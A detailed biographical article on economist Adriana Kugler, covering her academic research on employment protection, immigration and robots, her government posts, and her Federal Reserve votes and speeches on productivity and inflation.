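# Adriana Kugler: Labor Economist, Georgetown Professor and Federal Reserve Governor

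## Training, university posts and government service before the Federal Reserve

Adriana D. Kugler is an American labor economist and a professor of public policy and economics at Georgetown University in Washington. She has moved between universities and government since 2011 and is best known for serving as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Her term ran from September 13, 2023 to August 8, 2025, according to Federal Reserve History's *Adriana D. Kugler*, a biography written by the Fed's board.

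| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1997 to at least 2002 | Economics department, Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona |
| Before 2010 | Economics department, University of Houston |
| 2010 onward | Professor, Georgetown University, with leave for government posts |
| 2011–2013 | Chief economist, US Department of Labor |
| 2013–2016 | Vice provost for faculty, Georgetown University |
| May 2022 – September 2023 | US Executive Director, World Bank |
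| September 2023 – August 2025 | Governor, Federal Reserve |

A seven-member Board of Governors in Washington heads the Federal Reserve. The president nominates each governor and the Senate confirms them. A full term lasts fourteen years, but someone who fills a vacancy, as Kugler did, serves only the remainder of the term. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which consists of the governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Fed banks, sets interest rates. All of them take part in the discussion, but only twelve vote: the seven governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other presidents in rotation. The law gives the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, known together as the dual mandate. The Fed interprets stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year. These goals can conflict, because higher interest rates discourage borrowing and spending,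 which slows the rise in prices but can also put people out of work. A large part of a labor economist's work is studying how labor markets respond to such pressures.

### Education and academic career

Kugler spent her childhood and early teens in Colombia. She told McGill University's alumni magazine that the double-digit inflation she saw there in the early 1980s, and its effect on the poor, were one reason she wanted to serve at the Fed (Kertscher, 2024, *When she's not studying economic policy, she helps shape it*). She finished high school in Maryland and went to McGill, in Montreal, where she earned a joint honors degree in economics and political science in 1991. She recalled an econometrics class of four students writing code on old computers, and a first research job with the political scientist Philip Oxhorn on political movements in Latin America.

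She received her doctorate in economics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1997. Her advisers were Nada Eissa, David Levine and George Akerlof. Akerlof later shared a Nobel prize for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other. Kugler thanks all three advisers in *Employee Referrals and the Inter-Industry Wage Structure*, a working paper from December 1997. The paper examines why industries that pay well above the market rate also fill so many vacancies through the contacts of existing staff.

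Kugler used a 1982 survey that asked young Americans whether a current employee had referred them to their job. She combined it with other economists' estimates of how much extra each industry paid. Industries where the share of referred workers was 25 percent above average paid a premium of about 15 percent, or about 23 percent once she counted fringe benefits. Unemployment was also higher in the industries that used referrals most. The survey covered only people aged 14 to 27. She argued that this probably made her estimates too low, since other studies had found that older workers rely on personal contacts even more.

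Her explanation starts from efficiency wages, which employers set above the market rate so that workers have something to lose by slacking. A referral also discourages slacking, because the new employee would lose the support of the friend who recommended them, so the employer can get honest effort with a smaller premium. This helps only if the existing staff are honest, because people tend to refer others like themselves, and the firms with honest staff are the ones that have paid efficiency wages in the past. Referrals also bring in fewer applicants, so vacancies stay open longer. Firms that attract plenty of candidates can accept the wait and rely on referrals, while the rest advertise. Well-connected workers queue for good jobs through people they know, and everyone else answers advertisements for worse ones.

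The queue becomes congested because each person who joins it lengthens the wait for the others without taking that into account. Too many people therefore queue, and unemployment ends up higher than it need be. Kugler concluded that measures that make searching more costly for the unemployed, such as taxes on unemployment or subsidies for starting a job, could reduce unemployment by moving some of them to formal search. The evidence for this is limited, because the figures are correlations across industries, which fit her model but don't show that its mechanism produces them. She presented the work to a seminar at the Fed's Board of Governors about 25 years before she joined the Board.

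By then she was teaching at Pompeu Fabra, and a later paper, *Employee Referrals and Efficiency Wages* (2002), still lists her there. She also taught at the University of Houston before joining Georgetown in 2010. In 2007 the Labor and Employment Relations Association gave her its John T. Dunlop Outstanding Scholar Award for her research, most of which concerns the effects of public policy on employment and earnings.

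After her first spell in government, Kugler served as Georgetown's vice provost for faculty from 2013 to 2016, her one senior university post outside teaching and research. She oversaw policies for the whole teaching staff. The McCourt School of Public Policy's profile, *Adriana Kugler*, credits her with clearer criteria for promotion and tenure, a new framework for faculty outside the tenure system and a federal grant to support women in science and engineering. She presented this work as management experience when she later sought a seat on the World Bank's board.

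### Chief economist at the Department of Labor

The chief economist advises the secretary of labor, and the post is fairly new. Kleiner recounts in *Labor Economists Go to Washington* that it grew out of the early Clinton administration, when a cabinet member needed a role in economic policy to have much influence and Labor Secretary Robert Reich sought people with technical expertise in labor economics. Taylor describes the gap that the office filled in *Bringing Economics into Policy Discussions*. Most political appointees in the departments know how to get a bill through Congress, but few know much economics. Left to themselves, they discuss tactics and say little about what a policy would cost, what else the money could do or how to carry the policy out. Both accounts concern the office's earlier years, but Kugler had the same basic job of bringing economics to people making decisions.

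Kugler served as the department's chief economist under Secretary Hilda Solis while on leave from Georgetown, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's biography, *Chief Economist Adriana Kugler*. The country was then recovering slowly from the Great Recession. In her *Statement of Adriana D. Kugler* (2023) to the Senate Banking Committee, she said she had worked on job growth, unemployment and workforce development. Her Georgetown profile also lists the minimum wage, overtime, job training, immigration, workplace safety, retirement benefits, and unemployment and disability insurance. She also produced a series of reports on how various groups of workers were faring, using data from the department's Bureau of Labor Statistics.

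A list like that mostly describes the department's agenda. An adviser who "worked on" a policy may have drafted it or only commented on someone else's draft.

Many of the workers who look after elderly and disabled people at home fell outside the federal minimum wage and overtime rules, and the Labor Department wanted to bring them in. Kugler made the economic case on the department's blog in June 2012, and PHI's *Chief DOL Economist Backs Fair Pay for Home Care Workers* (2012) reported it. Home care had very high turnover. She argued that better pay and conditions would make the work more of a profession, which would improve care and leave fewer workers needing public assistance to support their families. These benefits would offset some of the cost of higher wages.

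The department extended the protections. Economist Nancy Folbre, writing in the *New York Times*, offered an explanation for business associations' opposition, which OnLabor's *Today's News and Commentary* summarized. She expected the rules to make it cheaper for families to hire carers directly, which would cut into the profits of the agencies that supply them. That objection concerns who gains and who loses, and does not rebut Kugler's point about turnover.

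The turnover argument came up again when the department later proposed to remove the protections. In Penn LDI's *Impact of Proposed Changes to the Application of the Fair Labor Standards*, a comment letter on that proposal, health economists warned that exempting home care workers would probably raise turnover and worsen the quality of care. They added that the department had misrepresented their research to support its case. Their letter supports the turnover argument Kugler made in 2012, but neither it nor her blog post shows how much her analysis counted inside the department. The post does show that she argued publicly for the rule, a decision in which the secretary, the department's lawyers and the White House all had a part.

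In 2014, Kugler published an article about the job, "Labor Market Analysis and Labor Policy Making in the Nation's Capital", in the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review*. Her government work also gave her topics for research. She told Kertscher that in government she sometimes found too little evidence on a question, and that she kept a list of such questions and took them back to the university to study.

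### The World Bank

The World Bank lends to developing countries, and its member governments oversee it through a board of executive directors. The directors vote on loans, guarantees, lending policies and the bank's budget. Each director's vote is weighted by the shares of the country or countries the director represents. The US director represents only the United States, the bank's largest shareholder, and takes instructions from the US Treasury. The US director's votes therefore represent the US government's position, even if the director helped shape it.

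Kugler had one of 25 seats on the World Bank's board, as Hill Heat's *Nominations of Adriana Kugler to World Bank, Ramin Toloui as Assistant Secretary* (2021) noted, and took over from an acting US director. The announcement by Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, *McCourt School Professor Adriana Kugler confirmed to lead World Bank*, is misleading about her role, because David Malpass, then the bank's president, led it.

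President Joe Biden nominated Kugler as U.S. executive director of the World Bank in August 2021, and she got the post eight months later. She had been a policy volunteer for his campaign, according to McCourt School of Public Policy's *President Biden nominates McCourt Professor Adriana Kugler for U.S. Executive Director*. In September, the American Statistical Association (2021), where she had chaired a section, wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee urging her swift confirmation. At the hearing on October 26, Kugler (2021) told the committee that an important part of her research was cost-benefit analysis, which compares a program's results with its costs, and that evaluating projects on the ground had taught her where they go wrong. She promised to press the bank on accountability and transparency.

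The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved her nomination on December 15, 2021, in a six-minute meeting that took up thirteen nominations together. The transcript, *Business Meeting* (2021), shows that two Republicans, John Barrasso and Ted Cruz, asked to be recorded as opposing her and two other nominees. Biden resubmitted the nomination in January 2022, for the new session of Congress, and the committee approved it again in March. The full Senate confirmed her on April 7, 2022.

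Georgetown and a senator whose speech appears in the Congressional Record (2023) both described that confirmation as unanimous. Wingrove and Saraiva (2023), in *Who Is Adriana Kugler, the First Latina to Be Nominated as Federal*, reported more exactly that it was by voice vote, in which senators call out aye or no and the clerk doesn't record individual votes. Nobody forced a roll call, which suggests that opposition was weak, but two senators had objected to her in committee, and the voice vote left no record of whether they still did.

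She took up the post in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When Kertscher asked which of her accomplishments there she valued most, she named the bank's work on food shortages and its budget support for Ukraine. The food work covered both immediate access to food and the longer task of increasing production. She said the budget support went out quickly and with safeguards. Both were efforts of the whole bank, and she used "we" when describing them.

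The same caution applies to the reform for which the Treasury honored her. In the autumn of 2022 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, whose earlier academic work with Akerlof was quoted in Kugler's 1997 paper on referrals, called for an "evolution" of the multilateral development banks. These banks, the World Bank and its regional counterparts, are jointly owned by governments and finance projects in poorer countries. In a speech that the think tank CSIS published as *U.S. Treasury Secretary Janet L. Yellen Addresses the Evolution of Development Finance*, Yellen said the banks should keep fighting poverty, but that climate change, pandemics and conflict now threatened that work and required decisive action of their own.

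By June 2023, the U.S. Treasury (2023) was reporting initial progress on all three parts of the World Bank reform: a revised mission, changes to how the bank operates and changes to how it uses its money. The financial part is the easiest to measure. A development bank borrows on the markets against the capital its member governments have put in, so if they let it lend more against each dollar of capital, it can expand without asking them for more. According to JD Supra's *Yellen attends Summit for a New Global*, Yellen said at a summit in Paris that month that the steps so far could free up as much as $50 billion in extra lending over ten years, and that measures across all the development banks might bring the total to $200 billion. These were estimates of what the banks could lend, and it was still unclear whether the money would reach borrowers and on what terms.

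The Treasury gave Kugler its Chase Award in the same month, according to her Georgetown profile, for leadership and contributions to the "MDB Evolution Team". The word "team" fits what is known of the effort, which involved many people. In Devex's *Ex-Treasury's Latortue urges bold World Bank reforms for relevance*, Alexia Latortue, who ran the Treasury's dealings with the World Bank under Biden, attributed the progress to a coalition of governments working closely with the banks' managers. Kugler held the American seat on the board while the first changes went through. The award is good evidence that the Treasury valued her work there, but it does not identify any particular measure as hers.

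Her term at the bank was to last two years. She left after about sixteen months, in September 2023, to join the Fed.

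## Four studies of how policy and technology affect workers

Kugler had been publishing research on labor markets for more than two decades when she joined the Fed. Much of it concerns employment protection, meaning laws or court rules that make it costly or difficult to dismiss workers. These protections keep some people in work, but they also make employers wary of hiring, because dismissing a new employee later may be too expensive. The net effect on unemployment is therefore unclear from theory alone.

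### Dismissal costs in Colombia

Colombia, where Kugler grew up, sharply reduced the cost of dismissing workers in 1990. Until then, an employer owed a departing worker a month's pay, at the final salary, for every year of service. Workers could draw on this money early for housing or education, and the employer could later deduct only the original peso amount, which inflation had eroded. After the reform, the employer paid 9.3 percent of the current salary into a fund each month, which the worker could access on leaving, so employers had already paid most of the severance by the time they dismissed someone. The reform also allowed temporary contracts of less than a year and made economic conditions a just cause for dismissal.

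In *The Impact of Firing Costs on Turnover and Unemployment* (1999), Kugler made use of the reform's limited reach. About half of Colombian workers had informal jobs, where employers don't comply with labor law, so a change in the legal cost of dismissal should not have affected them directly. She used household surveys from seven metropolitan areas in June 1988, 1992 and 1996, and counted workers as formal if their employers paid social security contributions.

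Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose formal workers had spent an average of 60 months in their current jobs before a reform and 54 months after it. Some of that 6-month fall could come from an economic boom that led workers in both groups to change jobs. If the average for informal workers, whom the reform didn't affect, fell from 40 months to 38 over the same years, the boom accounts for 2 of the 6 months, and the reform's estimated effect is the other 4. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

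Her actual averages were these:

| | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal workers, years in current job | 5.10 | 4.81 | −0.29 |
| Informal workers, years in current job | 4.02 | 4.04 | +0.02 |
| Months unemployed before a formal job | 7.33 | 7.60 | +0.27 |
| Months unemployed before an informal job | 8.73 | 9.77 | +1.04 |

Time in the current job fell by 0.31 years, or nearly four months, for formal workers relative to informal ones. The need for a comparison group is clearer in the unemployment figures, because time out of work rose for both groups after the reform. It rose slightly for people who found formal jobs and by a month for those who found informal ones, so formal workers' time out of work fell by about three weeks relative to that of informal workers.

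Kugler then adjusted for age, education, family circumstances, city and industry, and for changes in who worked in each sector. She estimated that the rate at which formal workers left their jobs rose by 1.06 percent relative to informal workers, and the rate at which they left unemployment rose by 1.61 percent. To calculate the effect on the unemployment rate, she assumed a steady state, in which as many people enter unemployment as leave it. The unemployment rate is then x/(x + a), where x is the rate of leaving employment and a is the rate of leaving unemployment, so it rises with dismissals and falls with hiring. She calculated that the reform had lowered unemployment by a third of a percentage point, about a quarter of the total fall between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Part of this reduction came from workers moving into the formal sector, where people lose jobs less often and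 find them faster.

That shift is also the main difficulty with the study. Formal workers made up 45 percent of all workers before the reform and 51 percent after it, so the two formal groups contained different firms and people. Kugler's model implied that the newcomers would be firms that adjust their staff less readily, so the simple comparison would understate the effect. To correct for this, she used firm size and the skills each industry required to predict who would be formal. The correction is weak, because large firms and skilled industries have their own patterns of turnover whatever the law requires. She defended the two variables as the only ones available that captured firms' reasons for hiring formally. Her estimates without the correction, 0.90 and 0.84 percent, are smaller but in the same direction, at least for turnover.

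Her later work scaled back the claim about unemployment, while the finding that turnover rose held up much better. In *The Incidence of Job Security Regulations on Labor Market Flexibility and Compliance* (2000), she concluded that the reform also partly explained why unemployment rose in the late 1990s. Firms with more freedom to hire and fire tend to hire more in an expansion and fire more in a recession. The surveys in the 1999 paper ended in 1996, so they missed the downturn. In *The Effect of Job Security Regulations on Labor Market Flexibility* (2004), she attributed 10 percent of the earlier fall in unemployment to the reform, down from a quarter.

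### Court rulings on dismissal in the United States

American employers have long been free to dismiss workers at any time without giving a reason, a doctrine called employment at will. Between 1972 and 1992, most state courts made exceptions to it. Kugler studied the effects of these exceptions with David Autor of MIT and William Kerr of Harvard Business School. Earlier research had mostly measured effects on employment, and the three economists wanted to know whether firms also become less productive when dismissing workers gets harder.

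In theory, job protection may affect only wages, because workers who value the security at what it costs the employer will accept lower pay in return. That no longer holds if some of the cost goes to a third party, such as a lawyer. A firm will then keep a worker who has come to produce less than he earns, as long as the lost output costs less than the legal bill for dismissing him. It may also choose new staff more carefully or buy more machines, and either could raise output per worker. The theory therefore predicts less hiring and firing but leaves the effect on productivity open.

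Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007), in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in states whose courts adopted an exception with changes over the same years in states whose courts didn't. Employers could seldom predict a ruling, because its date depended on which cases reached the state's high court and which judges were sitting. Census Bureau data provided annual employment at about 3.9 million workplaces from 1976 to 1999, and detailed accounts for some 5,700 manufacturing plants, most of them large, that operated throughout the period.

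Two of the exceptions had no clear effect. The public policy exception protects workers fired for reasons such as serving on a jury, and the implied contract exception holds employers to assurances in places like staff handbooks. The good faith exception, which only 13 states introduced, was potentially much broader. When a California appeals court applied it in 1980, employers initially thought the ruling banned dismissing anyone without good cause.

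In those states, year-to-year swings in manufacturing employment shrank by 5 to 12 percent after adoption. The number of new plants fell by nearly 8 percent, or about 9,000 establishments. Among continuing plants, investment rose by about 6.5 percent, while total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labor and capital used, fell by roughly 1.5 to 2 percent. Labor productivity, measured here as shipments per employee, rose in most of the estimates because the plants had invested more and taken on more non-production staff, even though they had become less efficient overall.

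The effect on job flows peaked about three years after a ruling and then faded. Employers seem to have overestimated the legal risk. Journals for personnel managers had exaggerated it, and in 1988 California's supreme court greatly narrowed the 1980 ruling.

Manufacturing employment grew by about 8 percent after states adopted the good faith exception, far more than a rule against dismissal could plausibly cause, and in the continuing plants the growth began a year before adoption. California and Arizona, the two largest adopters, had unusually strong job growth in the late 1980s, probably for unrelated reasons, and whatever drove it could have distorted the other estimates too. Excluding California removes most of the anomaly, but Autor and colleagues were reluctant to drop the state because its ruling was the landmark case.

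They called their findings "suggestive but tentative", which fairly describes the productivity result. Productivity was already a little low in the adopting states before the rulings, although it fell further afterwards. The evidence on job flows is stronger, because job flows began to decline only after the rulings. That decline remains when California is excluded, though it is estimated less precisely.

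### Immigration and rigid markets in Europe

Kugler and the MIT economist Joshua Angrist suspected that employment protection could make native workers more vulnerable to competition from immigrants, although one argument for it is that it shields them from newcomers who would do the same job for less. Dismissal costs apply mainly to natives, since immigrants more often work on temporary contracts, outside unions or illegally, and this makes natives more expensive to employ. If wages can't fall, more of the adjustment to immigration has to come through lost jobs. In one of their illustrative calculations, natives lose three times as many jobs when wages are fixed.

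Rules on starting a business also matter. Immigration tends to raise profits, which attracts new firms that hire both natives and immigrants. High entry costs slow this process, so the jobs that would have replaced the lost ones are created late or not at all.

In *Protective or Counter-Productive?*, Angrist and Kugler (2003) used labor force surveys from 18 European countries between 1983 and 1999 to relate natives' employment rate to the share of the labor force from outside the European Union. A simple comparison like this probably understates any harm to natives, because immigrants tend to go where the jobs are. A booming country may have many immigrants and high native employment even if some natives lose work to immigrants.

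They therefore needed an instrument, something that changes the number of immigrants a country receives but has no other connection with native jobs. They used the wars in the former Yugoslavia, which sent refugees disproportionately to nearby countries and had nothing to do with job prospects there. The instrument was a country's distance from Sarajevo between 1991 and 1997, and from Pristina during the Kosovo war years of 1998 and 1999. An extra 500 miles lowered the immigrant share by 30 to 40 percent during the Bosnian war. Angrist and Kugler first predicted each country's immigrant share from these distances, then related native employment to the predicted share. This left out the immigration that good job prospects had attracted. Distance from the wars did not predict migration from other EU countries, which suggests that it reflected refugee flows and not a general tendency of migrants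 to choose the nearby countries.

For men, the plain comparison implied that natives would lose about 35 jobs for every 100 additional immigrants in a country where 5 percent of the labor force came from outside the EU. Using the instrument raised the estimate to about 83. The larger figure follows roughly from the finding that a 10 percent rise in the immigrant share lowered native employment by half a percent. If immigrants are 5 percent of the labor force, that rise also equals half a percent of the labor force, so natives lose almost as many jobs as there are new immigrants. Studies of the United States had generally found small effects, and Angrist and Kugler suggested that Europe's more restrictive rules might explain the difference.

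Native men's job losses from immigration were also larger in European countries with more restrictive rules. In the plain comparison, a 10 percent rise in the immigrant share cut native men's employment by 0.27 percent in a country with typical rules. The loss was 0.42 percent where labor standards were stricter by about the difference between Denmark and Belgium, and 0.46 percent where barriers to starting a business were higher by about the difference between Germany and France. More generous unemployment benefits had a similar effect in this comparison but no clear effect with the instrument.

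The instrument is the most doubtful part of the study. For women, it produced estimates of job losses too large to believe. Angrist and Kugler attribute this to long-run trends: the share of women in work rose by 17.5 percentage points in Ireland between 1990 and 1998 but by only 3.3 in Italy, which is much closer to the Balkans. Faster growth in distant countries made refugees appear to reduce women's employment in nearby ones. Angrist and Kugler left women out of the analysis of rules and institutions. When they allowed each country its own trend, the overall estimate for men shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

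They responded by treating the plain and instrumented estimates as rough lower and upper limits on the true effect, which leaves a wide range. The most robust result was for barriers to starting a business, which remained significant on its own even with country trends included. The study is therefore better evidence against rules that keep new firms out than against employment protection.

Labor rules barely changed within most of these countries, so the data could not isolate the rules' effect on employment. Kugler had studied that question in Spain with J. F. Jimeno and V. Hernanz, and found that employment rose after a sharp cut in dismissal costs and payroll taxes for certain groups. She later studied the United States in *Effects of Low-Skilled Immigration on U.S. Natives* (2008), using Hurricane Mitch, which struck Central America in 1998, as the outside shock.

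### American robots and Colombian pay

Robots in the United States can harm workers in a country that has few robots of its own. Suppose an American manufacturer buys parts from Colombia because labor is cheap there. If industrial robots lower the cost of making the parts at home, the manufacturer may stop importing them, and the Colombian supplier would then need fewer workers. But robots can also help Colombian workers if American industry becomes more productive, expands and buys more from abroad.

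Kugler examined which effect was larger with Maurice Kugler of George Mason University and Rodimiro Rodrigo of George Washington University. They presented their results at the University of Maryland in November 2025, ahead of publication in the *European Economic Review*. Colombia suits the question because it has few robots and sends 35 percent of its exports to the United States. *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (2025) tracks the earnings of 2.9 million formal workers there from 2009 to 2016. The researchers measured exposure by the growth in US robots per thousand American workers in the same industry. They compared workers of similar age, sex, and past employment and pay in more and less exposed industries, and adjusted for Colombia's own robots, local internet access and imports from China.

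Working in a heavily exposed industry (85th percentile) rather than a lightly exposed one (15th percentile) lowered a worker's total earnings over seven years by 1.4 percent. Earnings per year fell, but the number of years with any earnings didn't change significantly. Exposed workers also started and left fewer jobs. The earnings losses were greater for older workers, high earners and people in large firms.

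Workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, while those who changed industry or location tended to lose most. Perhaps employers in the same industry pay for experience that is worth less elsewhere. But people don't move at random, and those who got good offers in their own industry and area may have been stronger workers to begin with.

The estimates might also reflect something other than American robots that hurt the same industries in both countries. To address this, Kugler and colleagues used robot adoption around the world as an instrument for adoption in the United States. The estimated loss in total earnings was then slightly smaller and only marginally significant, though the fall in earnings per year was clearer. The instrument works only if robots elsewhere affect Colombia solely through American robots, which is a strong assumption because Colombia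 sends most of its exports to countries other than the United States.

The trade figures partly support the proposed mechanism. Colombian exports to the United States fell in the more exposed industries, but mainly in primary-sector industries such as farming and mining. World commodity prices also affect those exports, so the overall decline is weaker evidence that robots replaced Colombian factory workers than it first appears.

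The conclusion about jobs has changed since 2020, when the three economists and Laura Ripani released a working paper, *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*. Using data from 2011 to 2016, they found that American robots reduced both employment and earnings in Colombia. The loss of employment no longer appears in the 2025 version, which measures each worker's cumulative earnings from 2009. Exposed workers spent slightly more time employed on some measures, so the harm shows up in their pay. Because the main sample is made up of people who already had earnings at the start, it provides little evidence about young people whom the exposed industries never hired.

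Kugler judged rules and shocks in much the same way in all four studies, by their effects on movement into, out of and between jobs and on how many people had work. The immigration study fits this pattern least well, because she measured native employment but dealt with the hiring and firing behind it only in theory. In the other three she could observe some of the movement directly, and those findings have generally held up better than her estimates of its effects on unemployment or productivity.

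## Her term at the Federal Reserve and her account of the economy

President Joe Biden nominated Kugler to the Board of Governors in May 2023, and the Senate Banking Committee held her hearing on June 21. The Senate confirmed her on September 7 by 53 votes to 45. Three Republicans, Mike Rounds, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, voted with the Democrats, according to The Bond Buyer's *Senate confirms Adriana Kugler to Federal Reserve Board*. She took the seat that Lael Brainard had left in February, for a term ending on January 31, 2026.

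Kugler was the first Hispanic governor in the central bank's 109-year history, as Bloomberg Línea noted in *Adriana Kugler Confirmed as the First Hispanic Fed Governor by US Senate*. Senator Bob Menendez of New Jersey had pressed Biden for years to appoint one. On the Senate floor, he cited a letter supporting her from 33 economists of differing politics and said she would uphold the Fed's independence. He also argued that the Fed's decisions affect every community, so its leaders should include someone who knew what it was like to be Latino in the United States.

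The Bond Buyer quoted none of her opponents, but the Senate's other votes that week give some idea of the opposition. Philip Jefferson became the Fed's vice chair by 88 votes to 10. Lisa Cook won a full term as governor by only 52 to 45, with the same three Republicans in favor. Most Republicans were therefore willing to back some of Biden's choices for the Fed, but objected to Kugler and Cook.

### Her votes on interest rates

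The FOMC sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans and which affects borrowing costs throughout the economy. The range was 5.25 to 5.5 percent when Kugler arrived, and the committee kept it there for a year. She then voted to cut it by half a percentage point in September 2024 and by a quarter point in both November and December.

Governor Michelle Bowman cast the only vote against the September 2024 cut because she wanted a quarter-point cut instead (Federal Reserve, 2024). In December, the only dissenter was Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, who wanted no cut (Federal Reserve, 2024). Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* lists one dissent for each of two cuts that year and none for the third, so the November decision was unanimous.

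In 2025 Kugler supported keeping the federal funds rate at 4.25 to 4.5 percent, and by June her main reason was the inflation she expected from tariffs. She voted with the majority that month, and nobody dissented (Federal Reserve, 2025).

Kugler never dissented. Michael Derby of Reuters counted only two dissents from the start of 2023 until the July 2025 meeting, which she missed. Bowman and Hammack cast those two votes in 2024. Governors rarely vote against the committee's decision, so Kugler's speeches are a better guide to her own views than her votes.

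### The two supply shocks

In December 2023, professional forecasters expected the US economy to grow by 1.3 percent in 2024. A year later it was on course for almost twice that, and inflation had kept falling. In *A Year in Review*, a speech to the Detroit Economic Club on December 3, Kugler (2024) explained the surprise by examining three sets of figures that had seemed inconsistent with one another.

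Two measures of the economy's growth differed in 2023. Gross domestic product adds up what a country produces, and gross domestic income adds up what people and firms earn from producing it, so the two should match. But output appeared to be growing by more than 2.5 percent and income by only about 1 percent. Hours worked were the same on either measure, so productivity growth was about 1.5 percentage points higher if the output figures were right than if the income figures were.

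The job figures were odd too. Employers were adding more than 200,000 workers a month, even though the share of prime-age people in the labor force was the highest since the late 1990s. With few people left to join the labor force, that hiring should have lowered unemployment, but the rate stayed flat. The government's survey of households also showed much weaker job growth than its survey of employers.

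Inflation peaked at 7.2 percent in June 2022 and fell to about 3 percent by December 2023, without the widespread job losses that earlier campaigns against high inflation had often caused. When core prices, which leave out food and energy, jumped by 0.5 percent in January 2024 alone, some economists wondered whether inflation was returning. Kugler thought the jump would be temporary, and by the second quarter the monthly increases were below 0.2 percent.

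Kugler attributed the job figures to immigration. At the end of 2023 she began to ask whether the official population estimates had missed many new arrivals, as they had in the late 1990s. The household survey is based on a sample of people, whose answers are scaled up to the estimated population. If that estimate is too low, the survey undercounts workers, while employers still report everyone on their payrolls.

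New arrivals would also explain the flat unemployment rate. Employers adding 200,000 jobs a month add 2.4 million a year. If the labor force grows by 2.5 million in that year, a 4 percent unemployment rate does not change.

In January 2024 the Congressional Budget Office published much higher population figures. Kugler said they showed about 6 million more immigrants than the official estimates had included. That number covers children and others who don't work, so the labor force grew by less.

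By mid-2024 the new puzzle was why consumers kept spending and output kept growing while the job market weakened. Average monthly job gains fell from 260,000 in the first quarter to under 200,000 in the second, and unemployment rose from 3.7 percent in January to 4.1 percent in June. Kugler suspected that workers were producing more per hour than the quarterly data showed. In September the government revised its estimate of productivity growth since 2020 to 1.9 percent a year, compared with about 1.4 percent in the five years before the pandemic. The revision also greatly narrowed the gap between the output and income measures.

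Kugler called the extra workers and the faster productivity growth positive supply shocks, meaning unexpected rises in what an economy can produce. Both let the economy grow with less inflation. More workers make it easier to fill vacancies without bidding up pay. Higher productivity lets employers raise pay without raising prices as much. If wages grow by 4 percent and output per hour by 2 percent, the labor cost of each unit of output rises by about 2 percent.

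This explains the growth better than it explains the fall in inflation. Half a point of extra productivity growth slows the rise in unit labor costs by about half a point a year, but inflation fell by nearly five points between June 2022 and October 2024. The average of 1.9 percent also includes 2021 and 2022, when inflation was surging.

Immigration probably did more, because it eased a severe labor shortage, but immigrants also spend money and need homes. Kugler (2025), in *A View of the Housing Market and U.S. Economic Outlook*, cited research showing that rents rise faster for a while after a wave of immigration. In Detroit, she had singled out housing inflation as still too high.

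The Fed's own policy is the obvious rival explanation for the fall in inflation, but Kugler left high interest rates out of her account in Detroit. Hammack (2024), explaining her vote two weeks after that speech in *Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland President Beth M. Hammack*, said monetary policy had "played an important role" in bringing inflation down. Kugler had said much the same in July 2024. In *The Challenges Facing Economic Measurement and Creative Solutions* (2024), she attributed the fall partly to recovering supply chains and partly to weaker demand as interest rates stayed high and households ran down their savings.

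The two accounts are compatible. High rates and recovering supply chains can explain much of the fall in inflation, and the extra workers and productivity help explain why inflation fell without a recession.

### Why productivity rose

Two months later, in *Entrepreneurship and Aggregate Productivity*, delivered at the Economic Club of Miami, Kugler (2025) considered what had caused the faster growth and whether it would last. She now put productivity growth at about 2 percent a year since 2020, compared with about 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2019. This baseline is longer than the one she had used in Detroit, but the gap is half a percentage point with either. Both baselines leave out the boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the recent rate would look less impressive next to it.

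A half-point difference in annual productivity growth compounds. An hour of work that produces $100 of output today would produce $110.41 after five years of 2 percent growth and $107.73 after five years of 1.5 percent growth, a difference of about 2.5 percent.

Kugler thought job switching was one cause. Americans lost 22 million jobs in the spring of 2020, and many later changed employer, occupation or city. Because employers were short of workers, people could hold out for jobs that suited their skills. The shortage also pushed firms to invest in labor-saving technology, such as self-checkout machines. She expected the gains from both to fade, and the job switching had already slowed. In the question session afterwards, she said the hiring rate was below its pre-pandemic level and the extra pay people got by changing jobs was back to normal (Hoover Institution, 2025).

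Kugler was more hopeful about new firms. In 2024, applications to start businesses likely to employ people were about 30 percent above their 2019 pace. Many new firms fail within two years, but the survivors tend to be the more productive ones, and they can grow quickly for several years. They also compete with older firms for customers and staff, which forces those firms to improve. Kugler noted that a similar surge of high-tech start-ups had preceded the productivity boom of the late 1990s. She also cited her own research, including the study with Autor and Kerr, on the benefits of making it easier to start firms and change jobs.

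It is hard to tell how much of the productivity growth came from new firms. They created 1.9 million jobs in 2023, 14 percent more than in 2019, but the increase was only about 230,000 jobs in an economy with more than 150 million. Any large effect would have to come from the growth of the new firms that survived and the pressure new firms put on older ones, and Kugler did not estimate either.

She also pointed to the euro zone, where business registrations had been flat and productivity had grown more slowly. But Europe had other troubles, including the energy shocks she mentioned in a speech in Dublin that May.

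In the Miami question session, Kugler discussed the neutral rate, the interest rate that would keep inflation at 2 percent while the labor market neither weakens nor overheats. She said that higher productivity and rising government debt raise it, while an aging population and foreign demand for US government bonds lower it. She called herself "a productivity optimist" and thought the neutral rate had risen somewhat, though by less than some others believed. On that view, the productivity gains that helped the Fed cut rates in 2024 also gave it a reason to stop cutting sooner.

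### Her remarks on artificial intelligence

Kugler gave AI only a few sentences. In Detroit she listed it last among possible reasons for higher productivity, saying it "may also be starting to contribute". In Miami she named it as a possible exception to the productivity gains she expected to fade. She said business investment in AI had picked up over the previous two years. She also said the internet and related innovations had raised productivity growth for about ten years from the mid-1990s, and that the benefits of AI "could potentially be that revolutionary and persistent". She did not mention AI in the question session.

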